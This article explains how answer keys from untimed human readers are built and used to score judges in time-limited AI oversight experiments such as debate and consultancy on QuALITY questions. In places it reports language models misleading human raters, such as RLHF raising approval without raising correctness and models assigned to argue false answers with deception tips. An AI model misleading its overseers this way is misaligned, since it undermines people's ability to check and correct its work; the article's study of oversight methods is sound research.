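# Answer keys from untimed human readers in time-limited AI oversight experiments

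## Why a time-limited oversight experiment needs an answer key

A time-limited oversight experiment tests how well people can supervise an AI system when they have too little time to check its work properly. Researchers give a person a few minutes to judge an answer about a text that takes perhaps half an hour to read. They then score that judgment against an answer key, which consists of answers from other people who read the whole text with no time limit. Researchers have run such experiments since about 2022, as part of a field called scalable oversight.

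### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which focuses on the supervisor's limited time. In its example, an office-cleaning robot would ideally be rewarded according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so the trainers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can do well on those by pushing the mess under the rug. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, focus instead on ability, and consider systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *When Honesty is Not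 Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states the resulting requirement that oversight stay reliable even when the overseer (the person or model judging the output) cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

This worry matters in practice because developers train language models partly on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not its outputs are true.

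Researchers have proposed several remedies, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. The evidence on whether these remedies work therefore comes largely from experiments, so the scoring method matters a good deal.

Keeping score is difficult here. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks into three kinds by what a human can do with them. People can perform some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others but can still recognise a good result, such as a robot doing a backflip. With the third kind, they cannot even tell whether a finished answer is right, because its flaw is too subtle. In the board game Go, for example, only a player roughly as strong as the program AlphaZero can tell whether one of its moves is any good.

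Scalable oversight is mainly about tasks of this last, uncheckable sort, where the experimenter can't check the answers any more than the overseer can. Suppose a researcher tests a method that should help people judge such answers, and her judges accept 80 answers out of 100. To find out whether they were right to accept them, she would have to know which answers were correct, and if she could know that, the task would not be uncheckable. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues also had no AI system of the right kind to experiment on, because none yet broadly exceeded human abilities.

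### Making the gap with a clock

Researchers can solve this problem by choosing a task that people can do and then preventing some of them from doing it, for example with a time limit, which is easy to impose.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, named two situations in which people cannot readily work out an answer. The text may be so technical that only a specialist can follow it, or so long that anyone could find the answer but only after a lot of reading. They chose long texts, and gave their judges 90 seconds with stories of about 5,000 words. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes for stories that ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, allowed three minutes. All three teams took their reading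 questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on long texts that Pang, Parrish and colleagues described in *QuALITY* (2021). Its recorded answers rest on the votes of people who had read the whole text.

This gives the experimenter two groups of fairly similar people answering the same question about the same text. The timed judges, who have only minutes, play the overseer, and the untimed readers supply the correct answer. Pang and colleagues recruited both the fast and slow annotators for their dataset from a single crowdsourcing site, so the gap between the two groups came mostly from how much time they had, not from talent or training. Many of the texts are also obscure science fiction, so general knowledge doesn't help judges guess what happens in them. Michael and colleagues checked this and found that in 91% of their debates, judges gave each of the two options a probability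 between 45% and 55% before hearing any argument.

Some researchers withhold the text from judges instead of limiting their reading time. Michael and colleagues did this, as did Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges saw only arguments and short quotations from people or models who had the story in front of them. Time still matters in this design, because debaters with unlimited rounds could quote the entire story. Michael and colleagues therefore lowered the judge's score for every extra round. Whether an experiment limits the judge's reading time or withholds the text, the answer key comes from people who read everything.

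A time limit is an imperfect substitute for a model that is smarter than its judges. Parrish and colleagues admitted that the limit made their task more artificial than they would have liked, although in their pilot runs it made almost no difference whether judges had 60 seconds or 120. Khan and colleagues raise what looks like the bigger limitation, which is that having more information is only one way a future model might be stronger than its supervisors. A judge who runs out of time could read the rest of the text later, so a time limit does not recreate the position of a supervisor who cannot follow an argument at all.

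### Sandwiching, debate and consultancy

These experiments follow a general design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model is better at the task than the non-experts in the experiment but worse than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the result at the end.

In the version Bowman and colleagues describe, the ban on expert help covers even what the experts have already written. The aim is a method that people can trust when there are no experts to ask, and a method that depended on experts without anyone noticing would fail then. Bowman and colleagues also introduced a shortcut. If somebody has already recorded reliable answers to the questions, the experts need not take part, because the experimenter can compare the non-experts' results with those answers. A time-limited reading experiment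 uses this shortcut. Its "experts" are ordinary people who read without a time limit and finished their work before the experiment began.

In sandwiching experiments, researchers test ways of helping the overseer, and two of the most common are debate and consultancy. In debate, two experts argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed it on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a baseline, a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Consultancy is a deliberately pessimistic model of everyday AI use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

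### Ground truth and answer key

The ground truth is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone has written it down. The answer key is the set of recorded answers, one for each question. Each recorded answer is called a gold label, and an incorrect gold label is a key error.

Researchers often use "ground truth" to mean both the correct answer and the answer key, which can mislead. Khan and colleagues warn that once models surpass expert knowledge there will be "no ground truth to rely on". A proof that no human can follow is still either valid or invalid, but there will be no key to check it against. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, built a benchmark of research judgment and describe using human judgment "as ground truth" for the tasks that are hardest to verify. They found that people often disagreed, so they concentrated on cases where people agreed. Agreement gives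 them something to score against, but the people who agree may still be wrong.

Even people who have read a whole story can disagree about the answer to a question about it. In the QuALITY data, the person who wrote a question and the majority of voters chose different answers about 4% of the time. In those cases, either someone who had read the whole text got the answer wrong or the question had no clear answer.

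### One question in three minutes and in forty

In an invented example, the captain of a stranded ship in a 5,000-word science-fiction story leaves her distress beacon off, and the question is why. Option A is that she is saving the battery for the heaters. Option B is that she is afraid of who might hear the signal. An AI model picks A and quotes a line from early in the story, where the captain complains about the battery. A judge with a three-minute limit looks up the line, sees that it is there, and accepts the answer.

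The untimed readers take forty minutes. Near the end of the story, they read that the captain finds a spare battery and connects it, but still leaves the beacon off because her passenger is a fugitive. They all choose B, so B goes into the key and the judge's acceptance counts as a mistake.

Now let the judge work through 100 questions of this kind, with these results:

| | Model's answer matches the key | Model's answer differs from the key | Total |
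|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 46 | 24 | 70 |
| Judge rejects | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

With the key, the experimenter can work out that the model is right 60% of the time. The judge made the right call on 46 + 16 = 62 questions, so the judge's accuracy is 62%. The judge accepted 24 of the 40 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 60%. This judge is a poor overseer, since someone who accepted every answer without looking would have scored 60%, only two percentage points lower.

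Without the answer key, the experimenter can't fill in the table's two middle columns and knows only that the judge accepted 70 answers and rejected 30. Those totals are equally compatible with a perfect judge, if the model was right on exactly the 70 accepted answers, and with a judge who was wrong every time, if the model was right on exactly the 30 rejected ones.

Without an answer key, the experimenter can still record how long the judge took, how confident the judge felt and how often two judges agree. In a debate, she can also count how often each debater wins. Khan and colleagues used this win rate to measure persuasiveness because it needs no labels, but they needed the labels to find out whether persuasive debaters led judges to the truth. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, human approval, the share of outputs that people consider correct, can be measured without a key, but the model's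 correctness, the human error rate and the false positive rate cannot. RLHF raised approval in that experiment while correctness barely changed, so anyone looking at approval alone would have concluded that the model had improved.

Even with an answer key, a good accuracy score does not necessarily show that people are overseeing the model. *Confirmation Bias* reanalyzes earlier work that had seemed to show a benefit from a simple oversight protocol. It suggests that participants were probably answering on their own when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. That strategy can produce a respectable score when the model is mediocre and the human's knowledge covers different things, but it provides no meaningful oversight of a much more capable model, because the human then mostly defers.

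### What has to be true of the slow readers

The design assumes that untimed readers are more accurate than timed judges, because otherwise comparing the two would not reveal the judges' mistakes. It also assumes that untimed readers are at least as accurate as the AI system, because otherwise the experimenter would count the system as wrong in places where it is right.

In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment with QuALITY, timed participants working without the model matched the answer key on 48.6% of questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Pooling four people's votes raised this to 50.0%. The model alone scored between 59.2% and 66.9%, depending on the prompt. The published figure for untimed readers was 93.5%, measured on a fresh group whose votes had not been used to make the key.

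The comparison somewhat favours the slow readers because other slow readers wrote the key. Any misreading that careful people tend to share would be in the key and be marked correct. But shared misreadings are very unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points.

The gap between timed and untimed readers is an average, and some individuals don't show it. Bowman and colleagues assigned five people to QuALITY with a five-minute limit. Without the model's help, one scored 89%, while the other four averaged 49%. The researchers suspected that the high scorer was an unusually gifted speed-reader, though they could not rule out cheating, and they excluded that person from the results. This was reasonable, because someone who can absorb the story in five minutes can't stand in for an outmatched overseer. But it also meant, as the researchers conceded, that they had selected people whom the model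 was more likely to help.

Extra time does not always improve accuracy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. Extra time helps with questions about a story, because the answer is in the text and a patient reader will usually find it. But a reader judging whether a research plan is sound may be no closer to an answer after forty minutes than after three.

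The assumption that the readers are at least as accurate as the model is harder to check, because the key can't be used to test it. Suppose the untimed readers had all missed the spare battery and chosen A, while the model had noticed it and chosen B. The experimenter would have recorded an error by the model, and nothing in her table would have shown the mistake. This is a small worry when the model gets about six questions in ten right, but it grows as models improve. On a superhuman task, where no human can reliably give or confirm the answer however long they take, the assumption is false.

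## Making an answer key with untimed readers

Most of these experiments take their answer key from QuALITY, a dataset that Pang and colleagues built at New York University in 2021 to test how well models read long texts. They didn't have oversight in mind, but both purposes require questions that readers get right only when they take their time.

### Writing the questions

The QuALITY team hired 22 writers through Upwork, a freelancing site. Half of them had taught English or literature at a high school or college. Each writer read a whole text and wrote ten four-option questions about it. Two writers worked on every text, so each text started with 20 questions. The builders of an earlier dataset had saved money by having people write questions from book summaries, and few of those questions needed a complex explanation.

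Writers earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for every question that met three conditions. Most untimed readers had to agree with the writer's answer, most had to find the question clear, and most timed readers had to get it wrong. The first two conditions matter because making a question vague is the easiest way to make it hard. On average, 4.2 questions out of ten earned the bonus.

Suppose one of these writers gets the story of the stranded ship from the example above. She asks why the passenger offers to walk to the mining station alone. Her options are that he would be faster without the captain (A), that he wants to be gone before any rescue ship arrives (B), that he has quarrelled with the captain (C), and that the captain is injured (D). She marks B as correct because the end of the story reveals that he is a fugitive. Option A is her best distractor (a wrong option that looks plausible)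 because the passenger says early on that he would be quicker by himself.

### Forty-five seconds with the text

To find out whether people could answer the questions without reading the text properly, Pang and colleagues next recruited readers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Candidates read a text of about 3,000 words and answered ten questions. Two of the questions were deliberately ambiguous, so candidates also had to recognise bad questions. Of the 148 candidates, 45 passed, and the team invited all of them to do both the timed and the untimed reading.

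Five timed readers answered each question. Each reader saw the question and its options with no time limit, then pressed a button to reveal the text. She had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. Then the text disappeared, and she had five more seconds to choose an answer. A blank counted as wrong. Other teams had made datasets harder by keeping questions that a model failed. Pang and colleagues used timed readers instead because the models of 2021 did so badly on long texts that their failures would have taught question writers little.

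The questions were meant to produce low scores from timed readers, so the team needed a way to tell whether a wrong answer came from a hard question or a lazy reader. One question in ten was a "catch question" that a single search could answer, such as who spoke a certain line. Timed readers got 83.8% of these right, compared with 48.2% of the writers' questions, so they were evidently trying.

In the invented case, three of the five timed readers search for "station", find the passenger's remark about being quicker, and choose A. A fourth guesses D. The fifth happens to look near the end of the story and chooses B.

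These timed votes define the HARD subset. A question is HARD if fewer than half of its timed readers chose the answer in the key. The subset contains 3,360 of the 6,737 questions in the final dataset. The question about the passenger would be HARD, because only one of its five timed readers answered it correctly.

The HARD label depends partly on how well these timed readers could skim. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned to search better, so a question of the same difficulty was more likely to become HARD if it came early. The label also depends on the answer key. If a gold label is wrong and the timed readers choose the correct option, they are all marked wrong and the question becomes HARD. The HARD subset therefore probably contains a disproportionate share of the key's errors.

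### The untimed readers and their vote

Three untimed readers then answered each question in the training set, and five answered each question in the development and test sets, which researchers use to score models. Each reader received one text and its 20 questions, with instructions to read the text carefully before answering. The job took about 50 to 60 minutes.

After answering each question, the reader judged whether it had a single best answer, had two or more equally correct options, or was unclear or unrelated to the text. She then said how much of the text a person would need to read to answer it, and which wrong option was the best distractor. The writers received these last two judgments as feedback. The first helped determine whether the question stayed in the dataset.

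Pang and colleagues took a majority vote of the readers' answers and the writer's own. They kept a question if one option had more than half the votes and most readers had called the question answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 (88.4%) met both conditions.

Suppose the question about the passenger is in the development set, so it has five untimed readers:

| Voter | Answer | Is there a single best answer? |
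|---|---|---|
| Writer | B | (not asked) |
| Reader 1 | B | Yes |
| Reader 2 | B | Yes |
| Reader 3 | B | Yes |
| Reader 4 | B | No, A and B are equally correct |
| Reader 5 | A | Yes |

Option B gets five of the six votes, and four of the five readers find the question clear. So the question stays, with B as its gold label, and the writer gets her $1.20.

Because the majority has to be strict, the writer can't break a tie. If three readers choose A, B and C, and the writer chose B, B has only two votes out of four and the question is dropped. But the writer can sometimes block a majority. If two of the three readers choose B while the third reader and the writer choose A, the vote is tied and there is no gold label. Three readers can overrule the writer only if they all choose the same other answer.

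### Replacing readers, and the cost

The team also dismissed any reader whose accuracy fell below 75% in a round. They threw out all of that person's answers from the round, collected new ones and recalculated the gold labels. They dismissed 11 readers, most of them after the first or second round.

As a second check, if a reader disagreed with the writers on at least 8 of the 20 questions about a text (40%), the team posted the text again and replaced that reader's answers. They assumed that the reader had misunderstood something crucial or hadn't tried.

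This is a sensible way to catch careless work, but it gives the writers more influence over the key than their one vote alone would. If a writer misunderstands a story and a reader understands it, the reader's answers may be discarded. Pang and colleagues had ten texts on which new readers kept failing the 40% test, and they suspected that a writer had misread the story and produced several ambiguous questions. They kept every reader's answers for those texts.

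All of this cost $9.10 per question, including money spent on questions the team later dropped, or about $61,000 for 6,737 questions. Untimed readers earned an average of $14.63 per text, about 73 cents per question, so adding another reader to a whole dataset of this size is a real expense.

### What the 93.5% measures

The 93.5% score for untimed readers comes from a sample of 20 texts with 367 questions. Pang and colleagues gave each question to three more readers who were new to that text and compared their majority answer with the key. The score was 97.0% on the easier half of the dataset and 89.1% on the HARD subset.

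Those percentages amount to about 24 mismatches, about 18 of them on HARD questions. With 367 questions, chance alone could move the overall figure by about two and a half percentage points either way, and probably by more, since the questions come from only 20 texts.

The 93.5%, usually called human accuracy, measures how often one group of careful readers agreed with another. In a mismatch, the new readers or the key may have been wrong, or the question may have had no clear answer, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone. Later rechecks of the key address this. The new readers may also have come from the same pool of 45 people, because Pang and colleagues describe them as new to the text but don't say they were new to the project.

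The official QuALITY leaderboard lists "human annotators" at 93.5%, in the same column as the models. A model that scored 96% would have matched the key more often than the three new readers did. It might be a better reader than they were, or it might share more of the original readers' mistakes.

### Paying readers to agree

Untimed readers earned $6.50 per text plus 50 cents for each question on which they agreed with the majority. The instructions said that an answer was "correct" if it matched the most common answer among the other workers and the writer. If there was no agreement, everyone got the bonus. On an average text, the bonuses came to $8.13.

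*Learning to Incentivize*, a 2016 paper on paying crowdworkers, calls a bonus for matching the majority of other workers "group output agreement". Such a bonus pays for the popular answer even when that answer is wrong. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes two people who earn money if they label a picture the same way. One of them recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that the other will, so she is more likely to earn the money if she writes "lynx". *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022) likewise warns that someone who expects a biased consensus may bias their own report to fit it.

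Rewarding readers for matching the majority probably didn't distort the answers themselves much in QuALITY. A reader's own answer after careful reading is usually the best guess at what other careful readers will choose, and someone who skips the reading can't predict the majority well. The exception is a question with a very tempting distractor, which the writers were paid to produce. A reader who sees that B is right but expects most others to choose A earns more by answering A.

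The incentive looks worse for judgments about clarity. From the second round on, a reader got the 50 cents only if she also agreed with the majority about whether the question was answerable and unambiguous. Individual readers called 92.8% of HARD questions and 95.1% of the easier ones clear, so a reader with doubts about a question would usually lose money by reporting them. Reader 4 in the table chose the winning answer but missed the bonus because she objected to the question. If readers learn from this to stop objecting, a rule that drops questions only when most readers object will drop too few.

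An alternative is to check readers against questions that experts have already answered, which some of the same researchers had done with short passages. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) made about one in ten questions a check of this kind. They paid bonuses for correct answers to the check questions and removed readers whose accuracy on them fell below 50%. Lehmann's review supports this approach. If the truth is available, it is better to score people against it than against each other, and in theory a small chance of being checked is enough to make honesty the best strategy. However, an expert must first answer the check questions, which takes about 25 minutes of reading for a QuALITY text, and the expert can be wrong too.

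### Choices for someone building a new key

Adding readers corrects individual slips, but it makes the key worse when most readers fall for the same wrong answer. Suppose a question has two plausible options and each reader independently picks the right one 90% of the time. A majority of three is then right 97.2% of the time, and a majority of five 99.1%. If the wrong option is so convincing that only 40% of careful readers avoid it, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five only 31.7%.

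The majority in a small vote can also differ from what most people think. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) used two datasets in which people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. They selected cases where the recorded label had won by three votes to two and collected 100 new votes on each. The majority changed in about 25% of cases in one dataset and 32% in the other. In one case, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the question is whether she is listening to music. The original voters decided three to two that she definitely is, but 93 of the 100 new voters said that the sentence doesn't settle it.

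I expect fewer reversals on questions about a story, because the text usually determines the answer, but a three-to-two vote is weak support for a gold label. Nobody is likely to collect 100 votes on long texts, since that would cost more than $1,400 per text at QuALITY's rates. A cheaper plan is to start with three readers and add more only when they disagree.

**Majority or unanimity?** Nangia and colleagues collected ten answers to each of 500 questions from every version of their dataset. They made the key from four of those answers plus the writer's, and tested it against the majority of the other six. For the questions that came out of their most demanding training programme for writers, stricter rules had these effects:

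| Votes needed for the gold label | Questions left | New readers' agreement with the key | Accuracy of RoBERTa, a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 464 | 92.8% | 80.6% |
| At least four of five | 383 | 98.2% | 84.7% |
| All five | 271 | 99.3% | 85.4% |

Requiring four votes out of five achieved most of the improvement and kept 83% of the questions. Requiring unanimity added about one more point and removed another 112 questions. The model's score also rose as the rule got stricter. Some of that rise must come from removing bad questions, but some probably comes from removing hard ones, which an oversight experiment needs. Michael and colleagues accepted that loss and used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

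Unanimity in a small group also proves less than it seems to, because a unanimous label can depend on whom the researcher hired. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowdworkers' and screened experts' judgments of which of two model outputs was better. On items where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the pairs still gave different labels 23.6% of the time. This figure shouldn't be carried over to reading questions, since preferences are more subjective than facts about a plot.

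**Should the writer vote?** The writer has read the text closely and knows what she meant to ask, but she is the person least likely to notice that her question can be read another way, and she earns more if readers agree with her. Nangia and colleagues gave the writer more power than Pang and colleagues did. Most of Nangia and colleagues' questions had only two readers, so the writer's vote could decide when those two disagreed. QuALITY's rule seems better to me because it requires more than half of the readers, not counting the writer, to choose the gold label. Under a stricter rule, the writer would not vote, and any disagreement with her would prompt a second look at the question.

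Pang and colleagues dropped contested questions from QuALITY, which makes the key cleaner and the scores easier to interpret. But every accuracy figure then describes judges only on questions that careful readers could mostly agree about. Many of the 883 dropped questions were no doubt badly written, but some may have been hard questions with a correct answer that only a minority found. A team with more money could send contested questions to additional readers, or to an expert who has to cite the deciding passage. Nie and colleagues prefer to keep the whole spread of votes and compare models with that, which suits questions where people reasonably differ. It doesn't help much in a debate experiment, where the judge has to be either right or wrong.

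Whichever rule a team uses to turn votes into an answer key, it should publish the individual votes as well as the winning answers. QuALITY does this for its training and development sets, so a researcher who wants a stricter key can make one without paying anyone to read the stories again.

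## What the answer key does inside an experiment

A researcher usually relies on the answer key several times before scoring a judge against it. She uses it to choose the questions, find a wrong answer worth arguing for, and assign one debater to the correct side. Often she also uses it to set bonuses, give judges feedback, and decide who can take part. Each of these choices can change the final accuracy figure, sometimes by more than the oversight method does.

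Five experiments with QuALITY questions, published between 2022 and 2024, use the key quite differently. In April 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with a story and a written argument for each of two answers. In October 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Bowman and colleagues also allowed five minutes, but gave people a chatbot to question instead of arguments to read. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both compared debate with consultancy, and didn't let judges see the story at all.

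All five score people against the key. Its other jobs vary:

| Experiment | Choosing questions and the wrong option | Assigning sides | Pay or ranking | Choosing participants | Who sees the key, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, April 2022 | Questions with a tempting wrong option | Half the arguments defend the correct answer | Bonuses for judges and writers | Pilot judges must beat chance | Judges after each answer; writers after the judging |
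| Parrish and colleagues, October 2022 | Reuses the April material | As in April, for counter-arguments | Bonuses for judges and writers | Best 16 of 32 judges stay | Judges after their second judgment on a question; writers between rounds |
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Not used: random questions, all four options | No sides | Not used: hourly pay | Top scorer on each task leaves | Participants after each question |
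| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | HARD questions with unanimous untimed readers; best distractor | One debater on each side; consultants on either at random | Leaderboards, with hourly pay | Not used | Everyone after each debate or consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | As in 2023, with more checks | As in 2023 | Not used: hourly pay | Not used: agreement and written explanations | Judges in training only, on easier questions |

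### Choosing the questions and the wrong answer

A QuALITY question has four options and these debates have two sides, so the researcher keeps only the gold label and one distractor, which should be plausible enough for somebody to defend. In the April experiment, a wrong option qualified if at least three of the five timed readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the untimed readers had named it the best distractor. Parrish and colleagues discarded questions with no such option.

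In the invented question about why the passenger offers to walk to the mining station alone, the gold label is B (he wants to be gone before a rescue ship arrives), but three of the five timed readers chose A (he would be faster without the captain). The April experiment could have used this question, with A against B. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues would have rejected it, because both teams required the untimed readers to be unanimous and one of the five also chose A. It could have appeared in Bowman and colleagues' random sample, with all four options.

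The two later teams filtered the questions further. Michael and colleagues dropped questions that untimed readers thought a person could answer from one or two sentences, since a debater could settle those with a single quotation. Khan and colleagues also required every untimed reader to call the question clear, and the writer's answer to match the gold label. They then checked each question by hand and removed those that made no sense with two options, such as questions with "all of the above" as an answer. They used each story only once, because a human judge who has seen one question about a story knows something about the next. That left 200 questions for all their human experiments, of which the final test used 47.

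These filters leave only questions on which careful readers all agreed and for which exactly one of the two answers offered was right. Someone supervising a real AI system can't assume that careful readers would agree or that exactly one answer is right.

The choice of distractor can matter as much as the arguments do. In the April experiment, judges who had only the story were right 70.2% of the time when the wrong option had qualified through the timed readers alone, and 62.5% when it had qualified through the untimed readers alone. These were different questions, and Parrish and colleagues had no compelling explanation for the difference. Still, a gap of nearly eight points is larger than any difference that adding arguments to the quotations made. On questions whose wrong option met both criteria, which were about half of the total, the results were:

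| What judges had for 90 seconds | Correct |
|---|---|
| Story only | 68.0% |
| Story and short quotations chosen by the writers | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% |

The quotations helped a little and the arguments added nothing, which was also the overall finding.

### Putting someone on the wrong side

To test whether judges can resist bad arguments, a researcher needs someone to make such arguments. She can use the answer key to assign the gold label to one debater and the distractor to the other, or to have a consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time.

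It is hard to keep the judge from noticing which answer is correct. In April 2022, the writers didn't know which answers were correct until they received their bonuses. Khan and colleagues, whose debaters were language models, gave both sides identical instructions. They had tried separate instructions, such as tips on deception for the debater with the wrong answer, and judges became more accurate, but usually because that debater had admitted its answer was wrong. Someone without an answer key couldn't get this benefit, because they wouldn't know which debater to give which instructions.

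Judges can also pick up clues from timing and from the balance of right and wrong answers. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so Michael and colleagues hid each speech until both were ready. Khan and colleagues chose each consultant's side at random instead of giving every judge equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants. With equal numbers, a judge who had believed the first several consultants would have had a reason to doubt the rest.

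Once the researcher knows which experts were defending the right answer, she can separate the cases in which judges believed the truth from those in which they resisted a falsehood. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies, where guessing would give 50%. Dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time. The team also used GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, as the expert. Judges did better when GPT-4 was defending the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%), perhaps because it lied badly. Accuracy with GPT-4 was about the same in debate (78%) and consultancy (80%).

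The evidence for human debate's ten-point advantage is moderately good. It comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the team calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. That calculation treats every session as independent, although many shared a story or even a question. The team introduced consultancy only in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates, so the two conditions didn't have quite the same participants.

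### Paying people by the key

Parrish and colleagues changed the pay rule halfway through their October 2022 experiment. Judges answered on a seven-point slider, with full confidence in one answer at each end and abstention in the middle. Under the first rule, a judge gained 60 cents for being fully confident and right, lost 60 cents for being fully confident and wrong, and gained 15 cents for abstaining. Abstaining was the better choice for a judge less than about 60% sure. Many judges still seemed too confident, so the researchers changed the amounts to make abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than about 75% sure. They also told judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong.

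These are the results for the first of the two judgments on each question, before judges saw any counter-arguments. The last column follows from the others:

| Pay rule | Arguments? | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when the judge answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| First rule | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
| Stricter rule | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
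| Stricter rule | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |

Arguments lowered the share of correct judgments by two or three points, which was not statistically significant. Adding counter-arguments didn't make up the difference. Under the first pay rule, judges who had read both the arguments and the counter-arguments were correct 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who had read neither. The new pay rule lowered the share of correct judgments by about 12 points because judges abstained more often. When they did answer, they were right about as often as before. So the 74.8% is hard to compare with results from an experiment that used a different pay rule. In April, for instance, judges earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for each correct answer, which gave them an incentive to guess.

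Michael and colleagues paid by the hour and used the key to rank people instead. At the end of a debate, the judge gave each answer a probability, and her score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she gave to the gold label and t is the number of times she had asked for another round. Suppose she extends the debate twice and ends up 80% confident in one answer. If that answer is the gold label, she scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. If the other answer is, then p is 0.2 and she scores −2.32 − 0.10 = −2.42. A judge who stops immediately and gives both answers 50% scores −1. Over many debates, a judge gets the best average by reporting what she really believes.

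The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Judges with a consultant were right 74% of the time, but on average they would have scored better by stopping at once with 50% on each answer. They lost points for extra rounds, and when a consultant fooled them, they were often confident in the wrong answer.

### Showing judges the answers

Judges in the April experiment learned after each answer whether it was correct. Their accuracy rose by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The rise was similar with and without arguments, so it probably didn't distort the comparison much.

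Judges also learn from feedback whom to trust. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the beginning or after finding them too misleading. A judge who sees the correct answer can tell when a convincing argument has misled her. A supervisor who never learns the correct answer might keep believing such arguments for a long time. The distrust doesn't seem to explain the lack of benefit, though, because judges who reported it were as accurate as the others.

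Bowman and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each question so that participants could tell which ways of questioning the chatbot worked. They acknowledged that this removes one of the hard parts of scalable oversight, working out for yourself when a method is reliable enough to use. The measurable effect was small, with people using the chatbot improving by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work. They also finished all the assisted questions before starting the unassisted ones, so any benefit from practice would have made the chatbot look less helpful than it was.

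The instructions in that experiment also gave participants an advantage by warning them that the chatbot would get "less than three quarters right" if they simply asked it for answers. The researchers knew this only because they had scored the chatbot against a key. With a new system and no key, nobody could give the overseer such a warning.

Khan and colleagues came closest to the situation these experiments are supposed to imitate. Their judges spent a week on 24 training questions from the easier half of QuALITY, about articles from the magazine *Slate*, and saw the correct answer after each one. They then answered hard questions about science fiction without seeing the correct answers. The team wanted oversight methods that carry over from easy questions with known answers to hard questions without them. Real supervisors could also train this way, since there will always be some easier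 tasks that people can check. Only the researchers needed the key for the hard questions.

### Deciding who takes part

In October 2022, Parrish and colleagues hired 32 judges for a pilot and kept the 16 who performed best when they could look at the story. They based the five-minute limit on how long those 16 had taken. Bowman and colleagues instead removed the best performer from each of their two tasks. On QuALITY, this was the suspected speed-reader. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, it was someone who had scored 84% without help, while the other four averaged 57%.

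Both decisions make sense given what each team was testing. Parrish and colleagues wanted judges who would make good use of good arguments. The two people Bowman and colleagues removed had outscored the model. But such decisions affect the baseline. If the speed-reader had stayed, the average unaided score on QuALITY would have been about 56.7% instead of 48.6%, leaving less room for the chatbot to help.

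To avoid choosing judges by their accuracy on hard questions, Khan and colleagues cut 30 people to 21 by removing those who agreed least with the others and those who wrote poor explanations. Afterwards they ranked people by accuracy, which required the answer key, and got much the same order as ranking them by agreement.

### How much of the gap the chatbot closed

It is easy to compare the wrong numbers when scoring answers against the key, even though scoring seems like its simplest use. Bowman and colleagues gave participants a 52-billion-parameter chatbot with the whole story in its context. Participants asked it for quotations and searched the story to check that they were real. Both individuals and teams of four did much better with the chatbot's help.

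A natural way to judge this improvement is to ask how far it brought timed people towards untimed readers:

share of gap closed = (with chatbot − without chatbot) ÷ (untimed readers − without chatbot)

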